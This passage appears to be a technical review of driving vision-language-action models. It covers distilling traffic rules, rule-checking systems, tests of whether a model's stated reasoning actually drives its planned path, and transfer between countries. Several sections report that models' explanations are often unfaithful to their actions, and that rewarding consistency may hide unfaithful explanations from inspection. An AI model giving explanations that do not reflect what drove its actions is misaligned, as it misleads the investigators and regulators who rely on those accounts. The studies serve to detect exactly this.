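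For example, when describing Japan's red triangular stop sign, the student might give "stop" a probability of 0.2, while the teacher, which has the handbook, gives it 0.9. Training raises the student's probability. The handbook refers only to "this country", so the teacher can't simply name Japan, and the student has to learn to connect the rule with what the image shows. Because training uses the student's own answers, it corrects the mistakes the student makes.

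With no rule in the prompt, distillation raised overall accuracy from 57.9% to 75.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 61.0% to 77.3% for InternVL3-8B. The original models scored 70.3% and 77.2% with the right clause in the prompt, so the distilled models did at least as well without it. However, both distilled models had trained on the test questions, whereas the goal stated in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) is to match the teacher on held-out cases.

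The gains are also uneven. For Japan, the Qwen model's accuracy rose from 16% to 97% on perception questions, but only from 27% to 28%, close to guessing, on the Region questions about national rules. The model seems to have learned what certain signs mean without learning much else about Japanese traffic law. Some scores fell. The InternVL model dropped from 75% to 67% on Chinese perception questions and from 70% to 61% on Singaporean prediction questions.

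Ma and colleagues also claim that distillation makes a model less vulnerable to a wrong rule in the prompt. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Region questions, with the average over the six countries in the last column.

| Model | Right clause | Unrelated clause | No clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 61 | 40 | 38 |
| InternVL3-8B with DriveOPD | 67 | 63 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DriveOPD | 57 | 50 | 53 |

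The distilled InternVL model lost four points when the clause was wrong, while the original lost 21. But the original lost about as much with no clause, and the distilled model depended less on the clause because it could already answer many of the questions without one.

### Rules in the parameters or in the prompt

A model with the rules in its parameters doesn't need to look them up while the car is driving. It can't retrieve the wrong clause, and it doesn't have to process a handbook of several thousand tokens. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) presents this reduction in computation as the main purpose of such training. The reduction is smaller if the car would otherwise look up only one short clause at a time.

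Putting rules in the prompt has an advantage when the law changes. Under a January 2022 revision of the Highway Code, drivers turning at a junction should give way to pedestrians waiting to cross, whereas earlier editions gave priority only to those who had started crossing. A developer can replace one clause of the prompt on the day such a change takes effect, see which text each car received, and restore the old text if something goes wrong.

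When a rule changes, engineers have to train the model again, after editing either the reward formula or, with self-distillation, the handbook. DriveOPD's self-distillation training took six to eight hours per model on four data-centre processors. Testing probably costs much more. New training can alter behaviour unrelated to the amended rule, as the lower scores for China and Singapore suggest, so the developer has to test the whole model again.

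A model trained on the old rule could be given the new one in its prompt, but the two may conflict. *When Context Returns* (2026) tested 14 combinations of models and tasks, none of them about driving, after a similar kind of self-distillation. In eight of them, putting the original information back into the prompt made the model less accurate. That information agreed with what the model had learned, whereas an amended law would differ from it.

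When DriveOPD's prompt included the right clause, the Qwen version's overall accuracy fell from 75.7% to 71.6%, while the InternVL version's rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. That prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning but no clause, the Qwen version's accuracy fell further, to 68.4%, so the clause itself may have helped.

A developer can test for this conflict before any law changes. The developer picks scenes in which a single rule decides the action, such as a pedestrian waiting at a side road, and adds an invented amendment to the prompt that reverses the rule. How often the model follows the amendment shows whether text can still override its training. As a control, the developer replaces the amendment with an unrelated clause, which should not change the model's actions. If the model passes both parts, the developer could train it on stable rules, such as stopping at a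 red light, and put recent or temporary ones in the prompt.

The rules can also stay outside the driving model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, describe an earlier system, developed partly at the self-driving company Nuro, that checks the model's proposed manoeuvre while it runs. GPT-4o translated rules from the California driver's handbook into logical formulas, and an object detector finds the signs and lights that they mention. A Markov logic network, which gives each formula a weight, then chooses the most probable manoeuvre:

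P(manoeuvre) ∝ exp(sum of the weights of the formulas it satisfies)

Suppose the driving model proposes accelerating at a red light. If the red-light formula has a weight of 3 and the formula "do what the driving model proposes" has a weight of 2, stopping gets a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. The software then runs the driving model again with an instruction to stop. If the weights were reversed, the car would accelerate. The system learns the weights from recorded and simulated examples, so the driving model's proposal can outweigh a written rule.

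On a dataset of American driving videos, the share of proposed manoeuvres that broke a rule fell from 11.6% to 4.5%. A better training loss and showing the model similar past scenes together lowered the rate to 5.9%, and the logic network lowered it by another 1.4 percentage points. The 4.5% figure depends on how the team wrote the formulas. For example, the formula for a solid red light forbids accelerating and overtaking on the left, but it allows a car to keep its speed and drive straight through.

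## Checking that the knowledge affects the action

A driving model may write "stop for the worker holding a STOP paddle" and then plan a path that stops in the right place, but this does not show that the paddle caused the stop. There may also be braking cars ahead, and the car may already be slowing down. A car travelling at 8 metres per second and slowing by 2 metres per second every second will stop after 4 seconds and 16 metres if it continues that motion. A network that had learned only to continue recent motion would stop there too, and its language output could describe the scene correctly without affecting the path.

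Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) can choose an action without using their stated reasoning. *Alpamayo-R1* arranges the model's data in the order images, motion history, stated reasoning and trajectory, and each part can draw on everything before it. The trajectory can therefore depend on the reasoning text, but it can also depend directly on the images and motion history. The usual scores compare the text with a reference answer and the trajectory with a recorded one, so they can't show whether the trajectory depended on the text.

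The important property here is reasoning-action coupling, which is how much the action changes when the meaning of the stated reasoning changes. To measure it, a tester has to change one thing and run the model again.

| Change | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the reasoning and keep the images | Whether the path depends on what the text means | Any unfamiliar text may disturb the model |
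| Remove an object from the images | Whether the text and the path both respond to that object | The motion history still contains the car's reaction to it |
| Blank the cameras | How much the path depends on vision at all | The model did not learn to drive with blank images |
| Remove the motion history | Whether the model mostly continues its recent motion | A good planner needs to know its speed too |

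### Training without the reasoning

In an early study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025; not the Senna-2 team) removed inputs before training instead of afterwards. They built a dataset of about 50,000 samples from 61 kinds of scene in nuPlan. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for each sample, with access to the true positions of objects and the path the human driver later took. The team kept the images, explanations and numerical inputs (speed, past positions and route) in separate blocks so that it could leave any of them out, then fine-tuned many versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a few of two other models.

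A version that received only the numbers, without images or explanations, planned as well as the full version or better. Removing the numbers sharply lowered the planning scores, while removing the explanations hardly changed them. From these results, the team proposed the decoupling hypothesis, which holds that current training produces reasoning as a by-product and that the plan comes mainly from shortcuts in the numerical inputs.

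The sharp drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a model that used its reasoning perfectly would plan badly without the speed and route. Speed is hard to judge from the single grid of front, side and rear pictures that the model received, and without a route it can't determine whether to turn. The small effect of leaving out the explanations is stronger evidence.

Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which did little to restore the link. They present it as a direct attempt to strengthen the link, but the rewards covered only position, speed and answer format. A model could earn all three rewards without using its own text, so the failure is not surprising.

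Their quick test, which needs no training, shifts the car's recorded speed or past positions slightly and measures how far the planning score falls. A large fall suggests that the model relies on the exact pattern of past motion. The shifts must be ones a good driver would ignore, such as a few centimetres in an old position. Adding 1 metre per second to the speed would be too much, because at that speed a correct three-second plan could end 3 metres further on.

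Leaving explanations out of the training tests whether learning to write them improves planning. It does not show how a finished model uses the explanation it has just written, which it might still depend on heavily.

### Editing the reasoning of four models

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited the text produced by trained models. They tested Alpamayo-1.5, Alpamayo-R1 and two research models, AutoVLA and ORION. The Alpamayo models write one sentence and pass it, with the rest of the backbone's internal state, to the trajectory head. AutoVLA writes a longer explanation and then produces action tokens one after another. ORION's text is a series of questions and answers about the scene, but its planner reads a special planning token rather than the text. The scenes came from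 799 samples of DriveLM, which builds on nuScenes, and 349 driving events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset.

For each scene, the model first wrote its reasoning and planned a path. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with an edited version, kept everything else the same, including the random seed, and had the model plan again. They measured how far the new path was from the model's first path, rather than from a human driver's path.

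Any change of wording can move a path a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore had a language model paraphrase each explanation and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

Δ = d(edited text) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average displacement from the original path. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the 0.6-metre difference is attributed to the change of meaning.

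Two of the edits removed the content, one by deleting the text and the other by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three changed the decision. One replaced it with a decision from another scene, and another used a language model to rewrite it, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right". The last used a fixed template, which changed "stop to yield to the pedestrian" to a statement that the path was clear. The table gives Δ in metres, with the effect of blanking the cameras for comparison.

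| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Borrowed | Rewritten | Negated | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
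| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text to be present, but its meaning had little effect on their output. For AutoVLA, deleting the explanation moved the path two to three times as far as rewriting the decision did, on both datasets. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Rewriting the decision moved its path 0.639 metres more than a paraphrase did, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras (3.28 metres). Deleting the text had almost no effect, probably because the images and motion already contain enough information to choose the same path, so the text matters only when it contradicts them.

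Alpamayo-R1 responded to the rewritten decisions but hardly to the other two kinds. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version they ran had not received the reinforcement learning that Alpamayo-1.5 did, so this training may have strengthened the coupling. The two models also differ in other ways, including their backbones.

### How much is 19%?

Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak, but to judge how closely the path follows the text, it is better to compare the path's shift with the shift that following the new text exactly would produce than with the shift caused by blank cameras. Reversing a half-metre nudge should move the path by a metre at most. Changing "stop" to "keep your speed" should move it much further. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared stops after 25 metres, while one that keeps its speed covers 64 metres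 in 6.4 seconds, the length of Alpamayo's plans. Over that time, the two paths are about 13.5 metres apart on average.

An average of 0.639 metres could therefore mean that the model followed most of the reversed nudges and none of the cancelled stops, or that it followed every instruction slightly. Separate results for each kind of manoeuvre would show which is true.

The measure also doesn't record the direction of the change. If the text is edited from "nudge left" to "nudge right", a path that moves 0.6 metres to the left gets the same score as one that moves 0.6 metres to the right, even though only the second matches the edited text.

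A car that always followed the text would be dangerous. If a sentence is edited to read "the road is clear" while the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should stop. A safety engineer would want some resistance to false text, and the tests can't distinguish this from ignoring the text altogether. But if the car would stop for the pedestrian whatever the sentence was, the sentence didn't cause the stop and can't explain it.

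### Taking the truck out of the picture

For the second test, the team removed the object the model had named as its reason. Software found the object in every relevant frame, people corrected its outline, and an image-editing model filled in the background. Five people rated three editing models, and the team chose the one that was best at also removing the object's shadows and reflections. The team removed 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

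After an object was removed from the images, the new explanations never described it as present or relevant, so the text does depend on the images. But the paths didn't always change to match the new explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated the explanation that it was nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path hardly changed.

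Manalu and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and don't give a rate, so the example shows that the failure happens but not how often. The motion history may be partly responsible. They left it as recorded, so if the car had already begun to move right because of the truck, the input still included that movement after the truck was removed. A cleaner test would start before the driver reacts, or edit the history as well.

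### Left, right and the bend in the road

The third test needs no editing. Whenever a model's output gave its direction as left or right, the researchers checked whether its path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path matched the stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on DriveLM and in 66 of 74 on PhysicalAI-AV. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121. Chance alone would give about 78 matches in 155 scenes, plus or minus 6, so on this measure Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction carries almost no information about where its path ends.

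The comparison is probably unfair to the Alpamayo models. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths ended a median of 7 metres apart, which suggests that many were turns at junctions. The printed Alpamayo examples are nudges within a lane, and a bend can easily hide a nudge. On a bend of radius R, the lane moves sideways by roughly

y = x²/2R

over a distance x. With a radius of 500 metres, which is a gentle bend, that is 3.6 metres after 60 metres. A car that nudges half a metre to the right on a road bending left will end 3.1 metres to the left of where it was pointing, and the test will count a contradiction. A car that passes an obstacle and returns to the middle of its lane may show no nudge at the endpoint at all.

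Manalu and colleagues did not correct for curvature. They report that the median endpoints of Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths differed by only 0.01 metres. Random bends should cancel out in a comparison of medians if there are enough scenes, but 155 is a small sample for this. If bends scatter the endpoints by about 3 metres and "left" applies to half the scenes, the difference between the medians is uncertain by about 0.6 metres, so a true difference of one metre could easily be missed.

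A fair version would measure the largest sideways distance from the centre of the lane, and would score nudges, lane changes and turns separately. The researchers could also use the editing test for a simpler check of whether changing "left" to "right" moves the path to the right. Both paths in each pair are on the same road, so its bend affects them equally.

NVIDIA's own figures look much better. *Alpamayo-R1* claims that reinforcement learning improved the match between reasoning and action by 37%, to 0.85, on the rule-based check that also served as a reward. Neither test measures whether the action depends on the reasoning, because the two can match even when it doesn't. For example, AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 93% of the DriveLM scenes, but rewriting its decision moved the path only 8% as much as blanking the cameras did. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction,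 and if that instruction says "turn left", both the text and the path can copy it.

### Questions about causes

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models understand what causes the car's behaviour. It has 7,285 questions about nuScenes scenes and classes the visible objects as active, dormant or distractor. An object is active if the car would have moved differently without it, as with a green light at a junction. A dormant object, such as a pedestrian at the kerb, has no effect now but could have one within half a second. A distractor, such as a van parked well out of the way, has no effect now and could not have one within that time.

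Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a diagram of causes for each scene. People reviewed every diagram and corrected 46% of them. An independent annotator later checked 365 finished questions and disagreed with three of the answers.

The researchers tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose VLMs. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model, scored highest at 70.6%, against 45.8% for random guessing. Four of the driving models scored below chance. The researchers also compared four driving models with general-purpose models from the same family as their backbones. The driving models scored lower, by 2.3 points for OpenREAD, 8.7 for RecogDrive, 11.2 for UniDrive-VLA and 33.7 for Alpamayo-1.5.

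These losses should be interpreted with some caution. Answers that the software could not read counted as wrong, which the researchers think is why ORION got 0% on the multiple-choice questions. Alpamayo-1.5's 36.9%, on a test of mostly yes-or-no questions, could partly reflect lost answering habits as well as forgetting. RecogDrive's backbone is InternVL3-8B, but the comparison used the later InternVL-3.5-8B.

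Scores on the questions had almost no correlation with trajectory error in planning (about −0.1). UniDrive-VLA had the lowest trajectory error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are separate abilities in current models. With only 13 models, though, the 95% range for the correlation is roughly −0.6 to 0.5, so a moderate link in either direction remains possible. Comparing models also can't show whether a particular model uses its reasoning when it plans.

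The benchmark also includes 1,000 reference paths for altered scenes. For example, the prompt might state that the light had been red instead of green, and the model has to plan accordingly. Many models did not respond to the change. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89%, while other models overreacted. WiseAD did best, with a sensible change in 48.7% of cases. The cameras still showed the original scene, so a model that relied on them over the prompt would fail this test for a defensible reason.

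### Why two tests disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues also ran a masking test, in which they prevented a model from using its images, its motion history or its reasoning. They tested four models (Alpamayo-1.5, OpenREAD, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and Cosmos-Reason2-8B) on a single scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reasoning with five incompatible texts, which described a pedestrian approaching the crossing, a light that had turned red, a reason to accelerate, a left turn and a right turn.

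When the models had the images, the five texts produced nearly the same path. OpenREAD's paths began to spread out without images, and spread further without its motion history as well. Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even without either input. The two general models produced unusable paths without images. Chembu and colleagues call the reasoning in the driving models "ornamental".

These results partly agree with those of Manalu and colleagues. Removing Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning made no visible difference to its path in the masking test, and deleting it in the editing test moved the path only 0.005 metres more than paraphrasing it did. The results conflict on contradictory text, which had no visible effect in one test but moved the path by about half a metre or more in the other.

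The sizes of the tests probably explain much of the difference. The masking results are visual judgements, and a shift of 0.6 metres is hard to see in a drawing of a path that may be 50 metres long. The average over many scenes may also come from a minority of them. If the path shifted by 3.2 metres in a fifth of the scenes and not at all in the rest, the average would be 0.64 metres, and a scene picked at random would usually show no shift. The data also differed, since the masking test used nuScenes and the editing test used NVIDIA's own data, with text in the form that Alpamayo learned to write.

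The text should have had its largest effect when both images and motion history were masked, because it was then the only information left about the scene, but it did not. Perhaps the trajectory head failed on inputs so unlike its training data, or the replacement text did not reach it properly. Running the five texts on the 349 PhysicalAI-AV events and measuring the results in metres would help to explain this. For now, results from hundreds of scenes with a paraphrase control are stronger evidence than the result from one scene, so Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning seems to affect its path weakly rather than not at all.

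### Rewarding consistent explanations

Developers have tried to strengthen the link through training. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared 200 outputs from Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. Their remedy is Pinocchio, a small VLM critic that checks a driving model's output for contradictions.

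The driving model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a named manoeuvre, and then plans a path. Pinocchio checks five links: image to description, description to justification, justification to manoeuvre, manoeuvre to path, and justification to path. It gives each link a probability c of being consistent, and the training reward, apart from a term for correct formatting, is

R = −ADE + Σ ln c

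Suppose the model writes "slow down for the cyclist" but plans a path that speeds up. If this lowers one link from 0.9 to 0.2, the reward falls by ln(0.9/0.2), or about 1.5, the same drop that an extra 1.5 metres of trajectory error would cause.

The researchers trained on American driving and tested on about 20,000 German scenes. All five links were consistent in 61.4% of the outputs, compared with 57.5% for a model rewarded for matching an expert's reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for its path. The model rewarded only for its path had a slightly lower trajectory error, 4.17 metres against 4.32. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced both the labels for training Pinocchio and the final test scores, so part of the gain may come from matching Gemini's answers more closely. On a sample of 100 outputs, Gemini's answers matched the majority answer of four people 87 to 95% of the time, depending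 on the link.

A second test used 66 scenes into which Gemini had painted a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The text and the path both responded to the hazard, and agreed with each other, in 7.6% of scenes for the Pinocchio-trained model and 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes compared with three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Every model failed in more than 90% of scenes.

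Foutter and colleagues state that consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation but does not prove that an explanation is faithful. Rewarding consistency may even make an unfaithful explanation harder to detect, because it removes the contradictions that would reveal it.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that Alpamayo's reward for matching text and movement caused its large loss on causal questions, because the reward favoured explanations of typical driving. OpenREAD, whose reward graded answers separately from the path, lost very little. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the comparison covers so few models and none was retrained to isolate the effect of the reward. Even so, a team that adopts a consistency reward should repeat its knowledge tests afterwards.

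### Taking the explanation from the planner

In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) take the explanations in their training data from rule-based planners. Explanations written by people or by other models are guesses about why a driver acted, but a rule-based planner calculates its reasons, so they can be recorded. For example, a car-following planner might brake because it calculates a gap of 12 metres to the vehicle ahead, against a target of 17. The team ran three such planners in simulation, recorded these steps and turned them into text giving the scene, the active constraint, the options considered and the decision. They used the planner that had driven best in each type of scene, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B to produce both the text and the path.

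The table gives the average displacement error over three seconds and the miss rate, which is the share of paths that were too far from the planner's path.

| Training | Error, 3 cameras | Misses | Error, 8 cameras | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 0.47 m | 8.3% | 0.54 m | 10.1% |
| Short explanations | 0.28 m | 6.9% | 0.27 m | 6.5% |
| Detailed explanations | 0.26 m | 6.4% | 0.26 m | 6.0% |

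The gain is large, and most of it comes from the short explanations, which take less computation to generate. The gain is evidence that the explanations helped the model imitate these planners in open-loop simulation.

Gao and colleagues also claim that reasoning and motion are coupled "by construction", which is true of the planners that produced the data but not necessarily of the model trained on it. The model is a new network and can learn to write the planners' reasons while taking its path from the images. Its better paths could come from reading its own text or from features it developed while learning to write that text. Deleting and reversing the trained model's text, as Manalu and colleagues did with their model, would distinguish these two explanations.

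### Knowledge that reaches the path without the text

The model's world knowledge may still be useful when coupling is weak. The backbone may have an internal feature for "this person is telling me to stop", and the trajectory head can use that feature directly, whatever the text contains. The results on painted hazards are weak evidence that something like this happens. The Pinocchio-trained model's path responded appropriately in about 21 scenes and its text in only about 12, so at least about nine paths responded without a matching explanation, though some of those cars may have been slowing down anyway.

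A test for this route has to change the meaning of the scene while keeping the text the same. A builder could photograph the same worker with a STOP paddle and with a SLOW paddle, keep the motion history identical, and run the model on every combination of image and text. The distances below are invented to show how to read the results.

| | Text describes STOP | Text describes SLOW |
|---|---|---|
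| Image shows STOP | Car travels 12 m | Car travels 14 m |
| Image shows SLOW | Car travels 27 m | Car travels 30 m |

Changing the paddle in the image changes the distance by 15 or 16 metres, while changing the text changes it by 2 or 3. In this example, the paddle's meaning clearly affects the action, but mostly not through the text.

The car might still have learned about paddles from its driving data. To show that the knowledge came from general text and images, the builder needs to test signs that the original VLM understands but that never appear in the driving data, as in the emoji experiment with the robot arm. As with Senna-2 and DiMA, the builder also needs a control model with no earlier training on language. If only the pretrained model stops for these signs, the knowledge probably came from pretraining.

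The builder can also locate where in the network the knowledge affects the action. They record the internal features for the part of the image that contains the STOP paddle, then insert them while the model processes the SLOW image, keeping the text fixed. If the car stops, those features are enough to change its path. As a control, the builder also inserts features from an unrelated part of the image, because any disturbance might make the car brake.

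### Explanations after a crash and before a regulator

An investigator may find that a car generated the text "yield to the cyclist" just before it hit one. Foutter and colleagues show a similar mismatch in a painted scene, where Alpamayo-1.5 stated that it would yield but steered without slowing down. Such text is good evidence that some part of the network registered a cyclist, but it doesn't show that the trajectory head used this information or that the car was planning to yield. If the text leaves out the cyclist, the path may still have responded to one.

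The right fix depends on the cause. If the network never detected the cyclist, it needs better perception. If it detected the cyclist but the planned path didn't account for it, more examples of well-written explanations could improve the text without making the car any safer.

To find out what caused a car to take a particular path, investigators need to run the same model again. The car would have to store its camera images, motion history, route instruction, stated reasoning and exact software version, along with the random values that a flow-matching head starts from. The first step is to reproduce the original path from the stored inputs, since otherwise later differences could be accidental. The investigators can then remove a cyclist from the images, reverse the stated reasoning or alter the motion history, one at a time, and see which change moves the path. They need to repeat each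 test with several random starting values so that they don't mistake a chance difference for an effect of the change.

A manufacturer that gives such explanations to a regulator should label them as model-generated text unless it can show that they affect the driving. Useful evidence would be editing tests on the same software version that report results separately for stops, turns and nudges and give the direction of each change. AutoVLA's results show that a high rate of agreement between text and path is not a substitute for these tests, and a monitor in the vehicle that compares the two has the same limitation.

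Some designs leave better records than others. An adviser system like Senna-2 makes this kind of replay easier because the VLM's message is an input to the planner. A rule-based planner's log contains the calculation that selected the path. A VLA trained to imitate such logs produces text that looks just as precise but may not show how the path was selected, so anyone reporting to a regulator needs to make clear which of the two they are quoting.

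## Carrying the knowledge to other countries, vehicles and robots

Suppose a developer has shown that a STOP paddle makes a car stop in California, and now wants to sell the same driving model in London, fit it to a lorry or reuse its backbone in a robot arm. Five things can change in such a move.

| What changes | What should carry over | What the system has to learn again |
|---|---|---|
| The law | The purpose of traffic rules and the ability to apply a written one | Local rules, exceptions and signs |
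| Driving habits | The assumption that other drivers want to avoid a crash | How small a gap drivers accept, how they merge, what a honk means |
| Sensors and their positions | What a pedestrian or a paddle is | How a position in the image translates into distance, and where the blind spots are |
| Vehicle dynamics | Where the vehicle should go | How much steering and braking gets it there |
| The body | What the task is and which object it involves | Reach, grip and the movements themselves |

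World knowledge from text falls mostly in the middle column, so a model built on a language model might transfer to a new place or machine more easily than one trained only on recordings. Most items in the right-hand column require data from the new place or machine. The exception is the law, which a developer can supply as text.

### Looking up the local traffic code

*Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLaDA, an early method for adapting a driving plan to local traffic rules. It takes four pieces of text: the current plan, a description of the scene, a description of anything unexpected (such as another driver honking) and the local driver's handbook. GPT-4 picks one or two keywords from the plan and the unexpected event. A text search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain them, and GPT-4 uses those paragraphs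 to write a new plan. The method needs no training, but a keyword search can miss a rule if the handbook uses different words for it.

In one example, a driver from San Francisco plans to turn right on red in New York City. LLaDA changes the plan so that the driver turns on red only if a sign permits it. For a New Yorker in San Francisco, it allows the turn after a full stop if no sign forbids it.

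Another example, which the team presents as a success, is wrong for some drivers. A Californian is driving on a German motorway when an emergency vehicle approaches from behind, and LLaDA advises moving to the right, which is the American rule. In slow or stationary traffic, German drivers have to open a corridor, with the left lane moving left and the other lanes moving right. A driver in the left lane who followed the advice would block the corridor.

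The team asked 24 people to judge eight cases each, with the relevant law in front of them. Participants said the instruction strictly followed the law in about 70% of answers, and that it was very or extremely helpful in 83%. So in at least one answer in eight, a participant rated an instruction very or extremely helpful but did not say it strictly followed the law.

In a separate safety check, LLaDA made no dangerous suggestions in 50 examples each of stop signs, red lights, heavy rain and crossing pedestrians. With only 50 examples, the true error rate in each situation could still be up to about 6%. The right answers also hardly differ between countries, so a model could pass without ever having seen the local handbook.

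For the driving test, Li and colleagues trained a language-model planner on the Singapore part of nuScenes, where traffic keeps left, and tested it in Boston, where traffic keeps right. LLaDA's advice reduced errors only very slightly, with the average trajectory error falling from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. The test was open-loop, so each example started with the car already on the correct side of the road, and a planner that just kept going would stay there.

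The team reports that LLaDA was too slow to run while a car is driving, and that GPT-4V, the VLM that described the scenes, sometimes got them wrong. The version for human drivers also works only when the driver asks a question, and a tourist who doesn't know that a turn is illegal has no reason to ask. Newer models are faster and read images better, but GeoDrive-Bench shows that even recent ones may need to be given the relevant traffic rule.

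### From German law to Austria and Ireland

A developer could also train a model on one country's law and hope that this helps it with another country's. In *Enhancing Legal Reasoning in Pre-trained Language Models*, Siddig and Georges (2026) tried this with nine small language models that classify text instead of writing it. They trained the models on Germany's road traffic regulations in three ways. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows another in the law, match each passage to its section on a map of the law's structure, and judge whether an answer to a question is correct. Larger language models wrote the 12,554 question-and-answer pairs, and the test pairs came from ten sections that the training pairs didn't cover.

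On the German test, the best model's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers) rose from 0.57 to 0.86. Siddig and Georges then tested the models, without further training, on driving-theory questions from Austria and Ireland, leaving out those that needed a picture. Scores rose by 0.04 to 0.16 on the 963 Austrian questions. On the 625 Irish questions, scores rose by 0.002 to 0.08 for eight models and fell by 0.05 for a model pretrained on Hebrew. They attribute the larger Austrian gains to the greater overlap between Austrian and German rules.

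Some of the gain may come from learning the question format rather than traffic law. The researchers turned each four-option question into four yes-or-no questions. If one option in four is correct, a model that always answers "yes" has a macro-F1 of 0.20, and one that always answers "no" has 0.43. A model could therefore gain 0.23 by switching from always "yes" to always "no", which is more than any of the reported gains. Two of the models started with German scores of about 0.34, almost exactly the score for always giving the same answer on that test. Training on similar questions about another subject, such as tax law, would show how much of the improvement comes from the format.

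An overall score also doesn't show how often a model confidently applies the original country's rule in the new country, which is the mistake that matters most abroad. At an unmarked junction in Germany, the vehicle coming from the right has priority. Ireland has the same rule for roads of equal importance, although traffic there drives on the left. Japan also drives on the left, but the vehicle coming from the left normally goes first. A useful test would report results separately for questions whose answers differ between the two countries.

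Siddig and Georges had no legal experts check their questions, and they advise against using the models outside German traffic law without further validation. The study did not test the models on perceiving roads or planning movements, so it is evidence only about written rules.

### From California to Britain

A car that learned to drive in California would need all the following changes in Britain.

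| Situation | California | Britain | Mirrored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the road | Right | Left | Yes |
| Roundabout | Anticlockwise, give way to the left | Clockwise, give way to the right | Yes |
| Turn across oncoming traffic | Left turn | Right turn | Yes |
| Overtaking on a motorway | Usually on the left | Usually on the right | Yes |
| Turning at a red light | Right turn allowed after a full stop, unless a sign or red arrow forbids it | No turn without a green arrow | No |
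| Two cars arriving together at an unmarked crossroads | The car on the right goes first | Nobody has priority | No |
| Centre line of a two-way road | Yellow | White | No |
| Signal just before green | Red | Red and amber together | No |

A model could easily get the rule for turning on red wrong because the mirrored rule sounds plausible. If it has learned that "everything is the other way round", it would turn left on red, into the path of cars coming from its right on a green light.

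Engineers can make left-hand driving data from American recordings by flipping each image left to right and changing every recorded position (x, y), where y is the distance to the left, to (x, −y). This gives the correct lane positions and direction round a roundabout. But it also reverses the writing on signs, leaves the centre lines yellow and turns each lawful right turn on red into a demonstration of an unlawful left turn on red. The engineers have to find and remove the clips of those turns first.

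Some habits that are safe in California become dangerous:

- **Swerving right to avoid an obstacle.** In California, this usually takes the car towards the edge of the road. In Britain, it takes the car towards oncoming traffic, and two cars travelling at 80 km/h approach each other at 44 metres per second.
- **Treating a white line as a divider between lanes going the same way.** On a British two-way road, the oncoming lane can then look like an empty lane for overtaking.
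- **Checking mainly to the left before pulling out.** In Britain, traffic in the nearest lane comes from the right.
- **Finishing a turn on the right-hand side.** The mistake is most likely on an empty road, where no other vehicle shows which side is correct.

A language model used as an adviser could correct the last habit by sending the instruction "keep left" before the turn. But it would be too slow to prevent a bad swerve, so the driving model itself has to learn a new habit for swerving.

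Text can also be unreliable about left and right. "Left-hand drive" means that the steering wheel is on the left, which suits countries that drive on the right, and people often confuse the two. A caption in the LLaDA paper wrongly says that Singapore drives on the right and California on the left. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* also gets it backwards, describing a move from "left-hand drive in the UK" to "right-hand drive in the US". It would be safer to store each country's driving side as a fixed setting and look it up from the car's position than to let a language model work it out from text.

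### How much new driving data a car needs

Wayve, a London company that trains one driving network for many markets, has published the most figures on moving between countries, though all of them are company claims. To move its model from Britain to the United States, Wayve collected 500 hours of American driving data over eight weeks. It says the model's performance then came close to its level in Britain (James, 2025, *Wayve’s latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving*).

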